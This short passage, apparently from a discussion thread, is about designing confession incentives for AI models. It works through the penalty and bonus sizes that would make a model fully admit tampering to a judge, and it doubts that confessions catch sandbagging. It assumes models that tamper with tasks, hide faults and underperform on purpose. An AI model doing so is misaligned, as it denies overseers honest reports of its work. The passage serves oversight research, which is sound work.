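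One developer replied that they were working on giving the judge more computation than the model, and on a heavy penalty for leaving any tampering out of the confession. With these odds, the penalty would have to exceed 49 points to make the full confession the better choice. The critic suggested a bonus for the most serious fault that the model truthfully admits. A bonus slightly above 0.05 points would be enough here, but if the judge understood such confessions only 20 per cent of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4 points. The critic expected confessions to work for blatant cheating but doubted they would work for sandbagging on tasks where quality is hard to judge.
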